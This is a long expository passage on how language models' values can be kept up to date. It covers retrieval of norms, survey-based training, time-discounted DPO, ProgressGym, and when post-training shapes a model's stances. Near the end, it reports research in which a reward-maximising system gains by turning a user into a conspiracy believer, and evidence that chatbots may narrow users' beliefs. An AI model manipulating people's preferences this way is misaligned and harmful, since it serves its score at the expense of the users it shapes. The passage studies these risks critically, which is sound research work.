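Developers don't have to retrain a model after every survey if the model can look up the relevant norms. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, which uses a collection of 957,778 rules. All but about 4,000 are Chinese laws and regulations, and the rest come from school textbooks on morality, the guidelines of 57 companies and associations, and a database of social norms. A program converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program finds the rules whose numbers are most similar to the question's and adds those rules to the prompt. To change a norm, developers only have to edit the collection.

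The researchers tested 15 models. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Share of correct answers | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese law exam | 57.2% | 62.3% |
| Legal questions written from the stored rules | 84.4% | 94.7% |
| Professional ethics, written from the stored rules | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| School questions on morality | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Social norms | 56.1% | 56.6% |

The rules helped most with law. On the school questions about morality, six of the 15 models did worse with them. GPT-4's largest gain came on a favourable test. The researchers had generated its questions from rules in the collection, so the collection always contained the right rule. When they supplied exactly that rule, accuracy rose to 97.8%, so imperfect search had lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

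Law suits this approach because a statute has an official text, and a new version replaces the old one. Most moral norms have no such text, and a school textbook shows what its publisher approves of, which may not be what the public thinks. A better source would be a collection of survey results that lists each question's wording with the percentages and date of its latest wave. The main experiments in *Align on the Fly* keep the rules fixed, so they do not show how reliably a model would follow a norm that had changed.

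Looking something up also helps only if the model uses what it finds. In the study of the 2024 presidential campaign, models with web search were not consistently more accurate than those without. A search might miss the relevant survey result if the request involves a value without stating it. For example, someone who wants help choosing between two offers for their house will probably not mention anything that resembles a survey question about open housing.

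### Cost, delay, coverage and wording

| | Kim and Lee's model | Training on distributions | Looking up survey results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an update | $6 to $7 of computing per training run | A new training run, which costs more for larger models | Editing a database, plus longer prompts |
| Topics | Good where the survey has asked before, poor on new questions | Moderate gains on new questions | Only topics in the collection |
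| Effect on conduct | None, because it only estimates answers | Partial, judging by the value ratings | Depends on whether the search finds the right result |

None of these options can update a model before new survey results are released. When NORC released the 2024 results in May 2025, the answers were 5 to 13 months old. If the 2026 results also come out the following May, the newest figures available just before then will be well over two years old. In many countries, the wait for the next World Values Survey is even longer.

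Question wording is a risk for all three. When Kim and Lee applied their model to everyone in the data, it predicted that 37.4% would agree that same-sex couples "have the right" to marry, but only 27.9% that they "should have" it. This gap of 9.4 points is larger than the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations between 2021 and 2024, and it can't be confirmed from the data because no wave includes both versions. Combining surveys from several organisations should make a model less dependent on one phrasing. The gains from SubPOP on another organisation's questions are encouraging. Changes in survey method are harder to correct, because a model trained on the published series would treat the effect of NORC's switch to web questionnaires as a change in opinion.

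Training a model on survey results also makes those results useless for testing whether the model is up to date. A model that has learned the results of the latest wave will show no lag on those questions, even if everything else it has learned about people's values is still out of date. To find out whether an update worked, a developer would have to keep some questions out of the training data or wait for the next wave.

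## Giving recent human judgments more weight in training

New survey results arrive every year or two at best, but developers can collect human judgments of their models' answers at any time. A company that has done this for several years has a mixture of old and new judgments. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) train on the whole mixture but give older judgments less weight. Their method works well on simulated changes in preferences. It is less certain that it would update a real model's values, because common preference datasets contain little disagreement about values and a model's stances have largely formed before preference training begins.

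### Learning from pairs of answers

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns people's choices between two answers to the same prompt into scores. It assumes that each answer has a reward, a number for how good people find it, and that only the difference between the rewards matters:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

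In the older approach, developers train a separate reward model on these choices and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, which is usually the same model as it was before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It uses the fact that, if a language model strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, its own probabilities reveal the rewards:

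reward of A = τ × ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] + c

Here π(A) is the probability that the model gives answer A, π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant c is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting these rewards into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for one judgment in which a person chose A over B:

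h = τ × ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − τ × ln[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

loss = −ln σ(h)

At the start the two models are identical, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If τ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, h rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

### Why a change of mind looks like noise

None of these formulas includes the date of a judgment. Suppose everyone used to prefer A, everyone now prefers B, and 90% of the judgments date from before the change. No single pair of rewards fits both periods, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 90% chance that a person prefers A. The model would have learned the same thing from a population that always preferred A but chose B by mistake 10% of the time. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

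Son and colleagues therefore let the rewards depend on time:

P(people prefer A to B at time t) = σ(reward of A at t − reward of B at t)

The developer wants the rewards at the present time, T, but has only judgments from the earlier steps 1 to T − 1. The solution is to fit the present rewards to all the judgments and multiply each one's loss by a discount:

loss = sum over all judgments of γ^(T − t − 1) × [−ln σ(h)]

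The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Judgments from the latest step have an exponent of 0, so they count in full. With γ = 0.95, a judgment from ten steps earlier counts 60% as much, and one from 50 steps earlier counts 8% as much. The step from rewards to probabilities works as in ordinary DPO, because it involves only the rewards at time T. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary DPO.

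Son and colleagues call the method non-stationary DPO. It adds almost no computation but, like retraining on dated text, requires a reliable date for every item. At best it brings a model up to the present, since it does not predict future preferences.

### How strongly to discount

A low γ removes outdated judgments but leaves less data to learn from. Suppose a developer has the same number of judgments from each of 100 steps, and preferences flipped for the last 10:

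| γ | Share of the weight on current judgments | Effective amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 10% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 9% |

The middle column is (1 − γ^10) / (1 − γ^100). The last column gives the size of an equally precise unweighted sample, as a share of all the judgments. With γ = 0.95, the outdated judgments still outweigh the current ones, so the model would still rank the old answer higher. It would rank the new answer higher only if γ were below about 0.93.

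A sliding window, which keeps the latest judgments and drops the rest, could do better here. A window of ten steps would contain only current judgments and keep 10% of the data, both improvements over γ = 0.8. However, the developer would have to know when preferences flipped.

Opinion usually moves gradually, and repeated surveys are one way to estimate how fast. Suppose that each step is a month, that 20 people a month judge whether an answer in favour of legal marijuana is better than one against it, and that their views move at the same pace as the General Social Survey series, which rose 20 points in 14 years. Old judgments then pull the estimate below the present level, while a small effective sample makes it less precise. The next table combines both errors for 100 months of data and compares them with a question on which opinion is stable:

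| γ | Typical error, stable opinion | Typical error, opinion rising 20 points in 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.95 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.9 | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |

Discounting more than halves the error on the changing question but increases it on the stable one. A single γ for a whole dataset is therefore a compromise, and a developer might do better to choose γ for each topic based on that topic's survey history. But surveys measure the values of the public rather than those of the people who judge answers, and their results may come too late to reveal a reversal like the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations.

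### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the method's regret. Regret is the difference in average reward, by present preferences, between the best possible model and the trained one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of judgments, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B is the most that preferences can have moved in total. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many judgments. For standard methods that assume fixed preferences, the corresponding limit shrinks with √n, so four times as many are enough.

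The result holds for a particular discount, γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T)). If this formula gives 0.95 for some amount of drift, it gives 0.9 for four times as much. The proof covers both sudden and gradual changes in preferences, but it assumes that the developer knows B in advance. B measures movement in the parameters of a mathematical model, while surveys report changes in percentage points, so the developer cannot take B directly from a survey. The proof also assumes a much simpler model than a real language model, a similar number of judgments at every step, and a reference model that covers a wide enough range of answers.

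Another limitation is that the guarantee becomes stronger over time only if the change in preferences slows down. In this setting, the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of steps. If preferences keep changing at a constant pace, B grows as fast as the number of judgments, and the limit on regret rises with more data.

### Experiments with simulated drift

The experiments measure reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the answer that current preferences favour gets the higher reward. Rewards are calculated with the DPO formula. Random guessing would score 50%.

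The first experiment used artificial data and no language model. It had 100 steps with 20 pairs each. The true preferences stayed constant for the first 33 steps, shifted gradually over the next 33 and then stayed constant again. Non-stationary DPO was more than 80% accurate for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window of 33 steps eventually reached similar accuracy but needed more training. Wider windows that reached back into the period of change did worse.

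The other experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and did not include the sliding window:

| Simulated change | Result of non-stationary DPO |
|---|---|
| Gradual, from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| Sudden, from one automated judge to another | Up to 20 points better than ordinary DPO |
| Gradual, from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points better |
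| None | About the same |

The survey answers came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions on global issues with the distribution of answers in each country. Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO hardly helped. In the tests with a sudden switch, non-stationary DPO had the largest advantage over ordinary DPO when the change came late and the two judges disagreed on most pairs. In one set of these tests, it was no better than ordinary DPO when the judges disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer.

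These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. In the survey experiment, a third of the data came from after the change, and with γ = 0.95 that third carried 82% of the weight. For some of the sudden switches, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. Their formula gives γ = 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81.

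All of the drift was simulated, so the data don't show anyone changing their mind. The simulated changes were also large, because the researchers kept only survey pairs on which the two countries' preferences differed by at least 20 percentage points. By comparison, acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States fell by about 7 points between 2021 and 2024, and a majority still accepted them. Reward accuracy depends only on which answer is preferred, so it could not detect a shift that left the majority view unchanged.

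### Judgments with real dates

Recent studies of dated judgments suggest that some preferences go out of date quickly while others barely change. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained models to predict how people had judged texts written by other people. For five kinds of judgment, they trained one version on earlier years only and another on all years, then tested both on held-out texts from the later years. The scores are AUCs, the measure used for Kim and Lee's survey model, where guessing gives 0.5:

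| Judgment | Earlier years end in | Tested on | AUC, earlier years only | AUC, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets picked up a press release | 2021 | 2022–2023 | 0.668 | 0.734 |
| Readers upvoted a joke | 2018 | 2019–2020 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| A research conference accepted a paper | 2024 | 2025 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| An article was among the BBC's most read | 2022 | 2023–2024 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
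| A conference chose a paper for special attention | 2024 | 2025 | 0.587 | 0.595 |

Only the first two losses are clearly distinguishable from zero. The two conference tests allowed just one year for preferences to change. The versions trained on earlier years also had less data, which may explain part of their losses. The dates are those of the texts, and people may have voted later.

People's standards can change without changing which of two answers they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They included only models that had stayed the same throughout. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes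 from the same internet address, so new visitors cannot explain the whole rise. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

DPO learns from which answer wins, so discounting older votes would correct little in data like these. A method that learns from separate labels for acceptable and unacceptable answers would be more affected. Values may still have changed, because opposite shifts on different topics could cancel out, and the data include no prompts or answers to check for this.

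Preferences can also change on one criterion and not on others. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) studied 124,615 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. In the first three years, a paper whose abstract ranked at the 90th percentile for complex general vocabulary scored 0.075 standard deviations higher than one at the median. In the last three years, the difference was 0.002. In early 2025, a language model reviewed papers from all these years using the same prompt. It rewarded complex words about equally in both periods, so changes in the papers probably don't explain the drop.

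Discounting old reviews would weaken an outdated preference for complex words. It would also give less weight to good evidence about sentence length, because the human reviewers' preference for varied sentence lengths hardly changed. Zheng predicts that an automated judge trained on old reviews would keep rewarding complex words, but did not train one.

Some apparent drift in human judgments is only inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some questions over up to two weeks. People changed their answers to repeated questions about 6 to 20% of the time. For the 153 participants whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied most, models trained on one session's answers generally became less accurate in later sessions.

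Keswani and colleagues argue that reweighting is appropriate when people have changed their minds, while methods that tolerate noise are appropriate when their answers are randomly inconsistent. Discounting old answers that differ only by chance wastes useful data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but judgments from different years could often disagree even if nobody's values had changed.

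None of these studies compares discounted training with ordinary training. A direct test would need dated judgments and the full text of the answers. Researchers could train a model both ways on judgments up to a set date, then see which version better predicts later choices between answers that take opposite sides on a moral or political question. If discounting works as intended, it should improve accuracy on topics where surveys recorded a change and reduce accuracy slightly where they did not.

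### When a model's stances form

Even accurate, current preference data may come too late in training to have much effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the stances of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) through two stages of post-training. The models first learned to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and were then trained on preference pairs.

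At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

Fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, Llama 3 3B was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration. It reached about that level within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a collection of model-written examples, the same model was 1 point more likely to be neutral and 15 points more likely to be supportive. The examples leaned the same way as the models trained on them. Among those related to the test questions,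 72% of the WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on preference pairs with three methods. PPO is a version of the older approach with a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. They used two standard datasets and a synthetic one, in which each of 9,453 prompts had one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer rose:

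| Preference data and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, abortion | 5 points | 7 points | 11 points |
| Standard, immigration | 11 points | 2 points | 18 points |
| Standard, climate change | 20 points | 1 point | 27 points |
| Synthetic, favouring support for immigration | 0 points | 53 points | 15 points |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data hardly change a model's values because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. This explanation fits the DPO results well, since the synthetic pairs had a far larger effect. It fits the other two methods less well, because both moved the answers on climate change by at least 20 points with standard data, and neither moved the answers on immigration further with the synthetic pairs than with the standard ones.

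DPO also depended on where the model started. When the synthetic data favoured opposition to immigration, a stance the fine-tuned model rarely took, the model moved only part of the way and opposition did not become its main stance. (The paper gives a change of 0.46 for this run but labels it as support, which is probably a slip.)

### Whether reweighting can change those stances

Discounting older judgments only changes how much each pair of answers counts in training. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same side, even a recent choice between them is little evidence of people's views on immigration. A developer who wants to update a model's values therefore needs pairs in which the two answers express different values, and enough recent judgments of those pairs. With such pairs, the results for DPO are promising, because non-stationary DPO is the same method with different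 weights. The most difficult case would be a reversal in public opinion, where the fine-tuned model rarely expresses the new majority view.

The success of Son and colleagues does not establish that a model's answers have become current, because reward accuracy does not measure which answers the model gives. The reward compares the trained model with its reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an outdated answer 80% of the time and a current one 20% of the time, and training changes this to 70% and 30%. The pair counts as a success because the current answer has become more likely and the outdated one less likely, but the model still gives the outdated answer more than twice as often as the current one. Bhatia and colleagues classified the model's answers directly, which is a stricter test of whether its values have changed.

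It may be better to start by correcting the example answers. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, the reference model first learned to imitate the preferred answers from every period, with equal weight. If preferences changed late, most of those examples were out of date. A developer could discount the examples by age, as with the judgments, or have people rewrite the ones on topics where surveys show a shift. Neither study tested this. Asking the same survey questions of a model trained on updated examples and one trained on reweighted judgments would show which correction changes the answers more.

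## ProgressGym: following, predicting and influencing changes in values

Dated text, survey results and recent judgments can at best bring a model up to the present. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that this is not enough, because a model trained on today's preferences also learns today's moral mistakes and, since many people rely on its answers, may help those mistakes last. They propose progress alignment, in which a model learns from history how values change and uses this to get ahead of current opinion. ProgressGym is a set of historical texts, models and tests for developing such methods. Its first results give little reason to prefer extrapolating values over simply following them.

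### Models that stand in for nine centuries

The collection contains 38 GB of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents, almost all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, the researchers further trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on that century's text, producing 18 models. They then taught the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had selected because they expressed no opinions and referred to no particular period.

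These models take the place of people, and the researchers assembled 5,104 questions to describe the models' values. One question describes a student who has missed an assignment and can either accept the situation or blame a family tragedy. The researchers combine the probabilities a model gives to the answers into 19 numbers, one for each value dimension. Ten dimensions concern moral rules, such as not deceiving people. Five concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the other four are the traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated worldviews.

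The researchers compare two such lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions. This measure can make quite different values look similar. Suppose one model scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three dimensions and another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The two models rank the dimensions in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.73/0.77, or about 0.95.

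### The three tasks

Each task moves through history one century at a time. At each step, the model for that century chooses one answer from each pair, and an alignment method uses these choices to train a separate assistant.

In PG-Follow, the assistant should match the values of the current century. The score is the sum of the assistant's similarities to each century's model, with a maximum of 8.

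PG-Predict rewards similarity to later centuries. For each century, the score adds the assistant's highest similarity to that century or any later one. If the similarities to three centuries, from oldest to newest, are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the highest value is 0.9 each time and the total is 2.7. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 2.4. The maximum score for the whole task is 45.

An assistant that ignored the preference data and always answered like the 21st-century model would get a perfect score on PG-Predict, so a high score doesn't prove that an assistant can forecast. Qiu and colleagues call the score a measure of progress and say they make no prior assumption about its direction. The score still counts later values as better, although it doesn't require them to be, for example, more liberal.

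In PG-Coevolve, the assistant also influences people. At each step, the researchers train a simulated population first on the answers of the next century's model, to represent the normal course of history, and then on the assistant's answers. The score measures how closely the population comes to resemble later centuries, so an assistant that keeps repeating old values should score badly.

The main text describes the assistant and the population influencing each other. In the appendix's pseudocode, however, the assistant learns from each century's original model rather than from the population it has influenced. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested the assistant's effect on the population but not a full feedback loop.

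### Lifelong and extrapolative alignment

Lifelong alignment repeats ordinary preference training at every step, using only that step's choices. Its iterative version continues from the previous step's assistant, and its independent version starts again from the original assistant. Non-stationary DPO also uses choices from earlier steps but gives them less weight.

Extrapolative alignment projects people's preferences one or more steps ahead and trains the assistant on the projection. Suppose that approval of some practice was 40%, 50% and 55% in the last three centuries:

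| Method | How it continues the series | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Uses the latest value | 55% |
| First-order extrapolation, one step ahead | Repeats the last change of +5 | 60% |
| Second-order extrapolation, two steps ahead | Continues the changes of +10 and +5 with 0 and −5 | 50% |

The second-order method assumes that the slowdown will continue and turn into a decline.

The paper defines the order, M, in two inconsistent ways. The main text requires ∇^M ω = 0, where ω is an observation and ∇ is the difference between successive observations. With M = 1, the next observation would have to equal the last one, so the method would be no different from lifelong alignment. The theorem in Appendix H fits a polynomial of degree M to the last M + 1 observations, which means a straight line for M = 1 and a parabola for M = 2. The matching condition would be ∇^(M+1) ω = 0. A footnote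 treats lifelong alignment as order zero, which supports the appendix's definition, and the example above uses that definition.

ProgressGym's observations are choices, not percentages. Each counts as +1 if the century's model prefers answer A and −1 if it prefers answer B. If the projection is +3, the training data include the pair three times with A as the preferred answer, up to a limit of five times. The appendix's formula gives these results:

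| Preferred answer, oldest century first | Lifelong | First order, one step ahead | Second order, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A once | A once | A once |
| B, B, A | A once | A three times | A five times |
| A, B, A | A once | A three times | A five times |
| B, A, A | A once | A once | B five times |

The first-order method never predicts that people will change their preferred answer. It only gives more weight to pairs on which they have just changed it. The second-order method does predict changes, but the wrong ones. If people accepted a practice in one century and rejected it in the next two, the method projects strong renewed acceptance, because a parabola through −1, +1 and +1 bends back down. Lasting moral changes, such as the rejection of slavery, follow this pattern. Recording preferences as percentages would reduce the problem, since percentages can show gradual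 change.

### Results and failed runs

The researchers combined each method with DPO and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach that uses a separate reward model. They ran the experiments only on the 8-billion-parameter models.

| | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.579 | 7.034 | 23.251 | 31.683 |
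| Lifelong, independent | 4.275 | 6.913 | 16.841 | 31.336 |
| First order, iterative | 0.584 | 6.947 | 5.088 | 31.328 |
| First order, independent | 6.238 | 6.784 | 27.156 | 30.997 |
| Second order, iterative | 2.550 | 6.678 | 18.071 | 30.073 |
| Second order, independent | 6.753 | 6.624 | 29.489 | 29.807 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45 |

The best scores for following changes in values are 7.034 for lifelong alignment with DPO and 6.753 for second-order extrapolation with RLHF. These scores correspond to average similarities of 0.88 and 0.84 per century.

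The low RLHF scores mostly come from models that lost the ability to follow instructions after repeated training. Any round without usable answers counted as zero. Every DPO run averaged at least 0.83 per century, so an RLHF total of 0.584 probably means that nearly every round failed. Under RLHF, second-order extrapolation may have beaten lifelong alignment because fewer of its models failed this way, and Qiu and colleagues also attribute its advantage to stability.

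The DPO columns allow a fairer comparison. In both tasks and both versions, the score falls as the order rises, so lifelong alignment did better than extrapolation even on the task designed to reward prediction. The differences are small, and the table includes no margins of error and no score for an assistant that never changes. Such an assistant might score well too, because cosine similarities tend to be high.

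PG-Coevolve gave a different ranking. With DPO, second-order extrapolation scored 38.959 out of 45, compared with 36.650 for lifelong alignment and 36.538 for first-order extrapolation. With RLHF, lifelong alignment scored 38.645, but both extrapolative methods failed to complete the task. Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and present them as a source of hypotheses.

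### Whether historical models can replace surveys

The models that simulate people from past centuries are ProgressGym's weakest part. They start from Llama 3 and keep much of what it learned from modern text, whereas talkie learned almost entirely from text written before 1931. When the researchers asked the larger 13th-century model about God and the King, it replied that in many monarchies the King "is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds like a modern encyclopedia describing the Middle Ages.

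The historical text also has modern influences. Mistral-7B, a small language model, cleaned it and was instructed to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. One sample in the paper, dated 1269, begins with a modern transcriber's note.

Models of distant centuries generally differ more in worldview than models of neighbouring ones, with some exceptions. The models of all nine centuries are much alike on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. Another possible explanation is that the extra training barely changed Llama 3's original answers. The researchers acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

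Qiu and colleagues also analysed the texts directly. GPT-4 rated a sample of passages on five themes, and a statistical model extended the ratings to the rest. Religion peaked in the 16th century, which fits the Reformation, and fell sharply after the 17th. But for the 19th and 21st centuries, the statistical model predicted GPT-4's religion ratings less accurately than a constant guess would have, so the later part of this trend is unreliable. The mix of sources also changes over time, so a century with more legal documents may look less religious even if people's beliefs stayed the same.

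Steps of a century are also too long to show the changes that surveys measure. The entire General Social Survey, from 1972 to 2024, falls within two steps, and the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations wouldn't show in an average for the 21st century. ProgressGym can help researchers find out how an algorithm behaves when its target moves, because they control the target, but it can't show how many people held a view.

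### Whose preferences count when a system can change them

PG-Coevolve raises a problem that better historical models would not solve. If a system changes what people want, their later agreement with it does not show that it served them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with simple mathematical examples in which the same person judges an action differently at different times.

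In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first time, Bob dislikes this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later time +100. Over three steps, Bob's ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the system influences him and 0 if it leaves him alone. The best strategy for a system that maximizes this total is therefore to make him a conspiracy theorist.

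Relying on Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him that way, even if he later began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including these five:

| Whose judgment the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
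| The person at the end | What they wanted before the influence no longer counts |
| The person at the start | The system may hold them to values they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

They find that each of the eight either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Frequent retraining may not help, because someone the system has already persuaded may ask for more of the same.

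The artificial examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it will. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences. They suggest that the framework could extend to the changing values of a society but do not develop that case.

The comparison still shows a weakness in extrapolative alignment. Qiu and colleagues want it to predict what people's values would have been without the model's influence (the fourth row of the table), which requires data from people the model has not influenced. If developers extrapolate from the preferences of the model's existing users, the projection will include the effects of the model's earlier answers.

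### Evidence of feedback between models and users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study whether such feedback could fix a population's beliefs in place. They begin with a mathematical model in which people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from a language model's answers. The language model in turn learns from the people. They treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat what they believed before. They therefore count the same evidence again in every round and become more certain than they should be. The population is sure to settle on a false belief if

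number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the model's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the model. A value of 0.2 means that one side treats the other's belief as a fifth as precise as it appears. With 100 users and both values at 0.2, the product of all three numbers is 4, so false beliefs become permanent. With both values at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and everyone eventually finds the truth.

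Even with millions of users, the condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people usually give less weight to an opinion that represents a larger crowd. The language model in this example also has no knowledge of its own, and the users never talk to each other. The result concerns questions with a correct answer, so it applies to moral values only by analogy, unless we assume that moral questions have correct answers too.

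The researchers next ran a simulation with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion on a disputed topic. Another copy played an expert that summarised everyone's beliefs and reported the summary to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people that the expert was knowledgeable and how much to trust it, so their agreement is weak evidence about how real people would respond.

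The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. Qiu, He and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, this variety decreased among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5. To help separate the models' effect from outside influences, most of which change gradually, the researchers also checked whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model. It did after all three switches they could test. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found decreases on all six versions of the diversity measure, but only two were statistically significant.

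These results are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one. A new model version may refuse different requests or be better at programming, and either could change what people write about. The measure also tracks the range of concepts in the messages, and people can discuss fewer subjects without agreeing more about them. Qiu, He and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur and call for randomised experiments.

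Feedback would also make a lag harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of the public approves of something and a model's answers reflect 50% approval. If conversations with the model lower public approval to 58%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, even though the model hasn't changed. An experiment could detect this effect by randomly assigning people to use or avoid a chatbot and comparing how their opinions change.

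### Following public opinion or getting ahead of it

The best argument for matching current opinion is that a representative survey gives everyone a say, when otherwise a few companies would choose the values of systems that people use everywhere. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a step in this direction. The company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and made changes based on the disagreements. Asking people how a model should behave is different from adopting their moral views, though, because someone who opposes abortion may still prefer a chatbot that does not lecture people about it.

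It is also unclear what matching would mean in a single conversation. If 55% of people accept same-sex relations, a model that always expresses the majority view would overstate acceptance, while one that reproduces the split would tell some users that their relationships are acceptable and others that theirs are wrong. Opinion can also turn against a minority, and few people would want a model to treat gay users with less respect because acceptance had fallen by seven points.

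This last problem is a reason to look beyond present opinion. Majorities have accepted slavery and other practices that most people now condemn, and current majorities are probably wrong about something too. A model that could predict how people will correct such mistakes could help them do so sooner.

However, nobody has shown that models can do this reliably. GPT-4o predicted that acceptance would keep growing just before measured acceptance fell. On PG-Predict, extrapolation with DPO did worse than following. Qiu and colleagues add that moral progress often depends on new concepts, which past trends do not contain. An entry on progress in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but "open-ended, local, and non-linear", which gives little support to extrapolating from past trends.

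The main difficulty is that even an accurate forecast cannot show which values are better. If a developer in 2021 had correctly predicted that acceptance of same-sex relations would fall by 2024, hardly any supporter of moral progress would have wanted the model to become less accepting in advance. A widely used model could also make its own forecast come true by persuading people.

### Fixed principles and the range of views

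Principles that do not change with polls help protect people when public opinion turns against them. A rule that a model must treat all users with equal respect gives the same result in 2021 and 2024, and does not depend on a survey that may arrive two years late.

But somebody has to choose the principles, and that choice also reflects the time when it was made. A model that never revises them stays tied to people's initial judgment, which creates the risk of lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. General principles can also conflict. On open housing, one side can appeal to a homeowner's freedom to choose a buyer and the other to the buyer's right to equal treatment. Fixed principles therefore work best as a small set of firm limits, with some way to revise them that does not depend on the latest poll.

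A model could instead explain the main views without adopting any. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. An answer that 70% of each side considers fair would meet the standard better than one with 90% approval on one side and 60% on the other, although the second has the higher average. Stray rejects the simpler goal of having no effect on people's beliefs, because a system with that goal would lie to stop someone from changing their mind.

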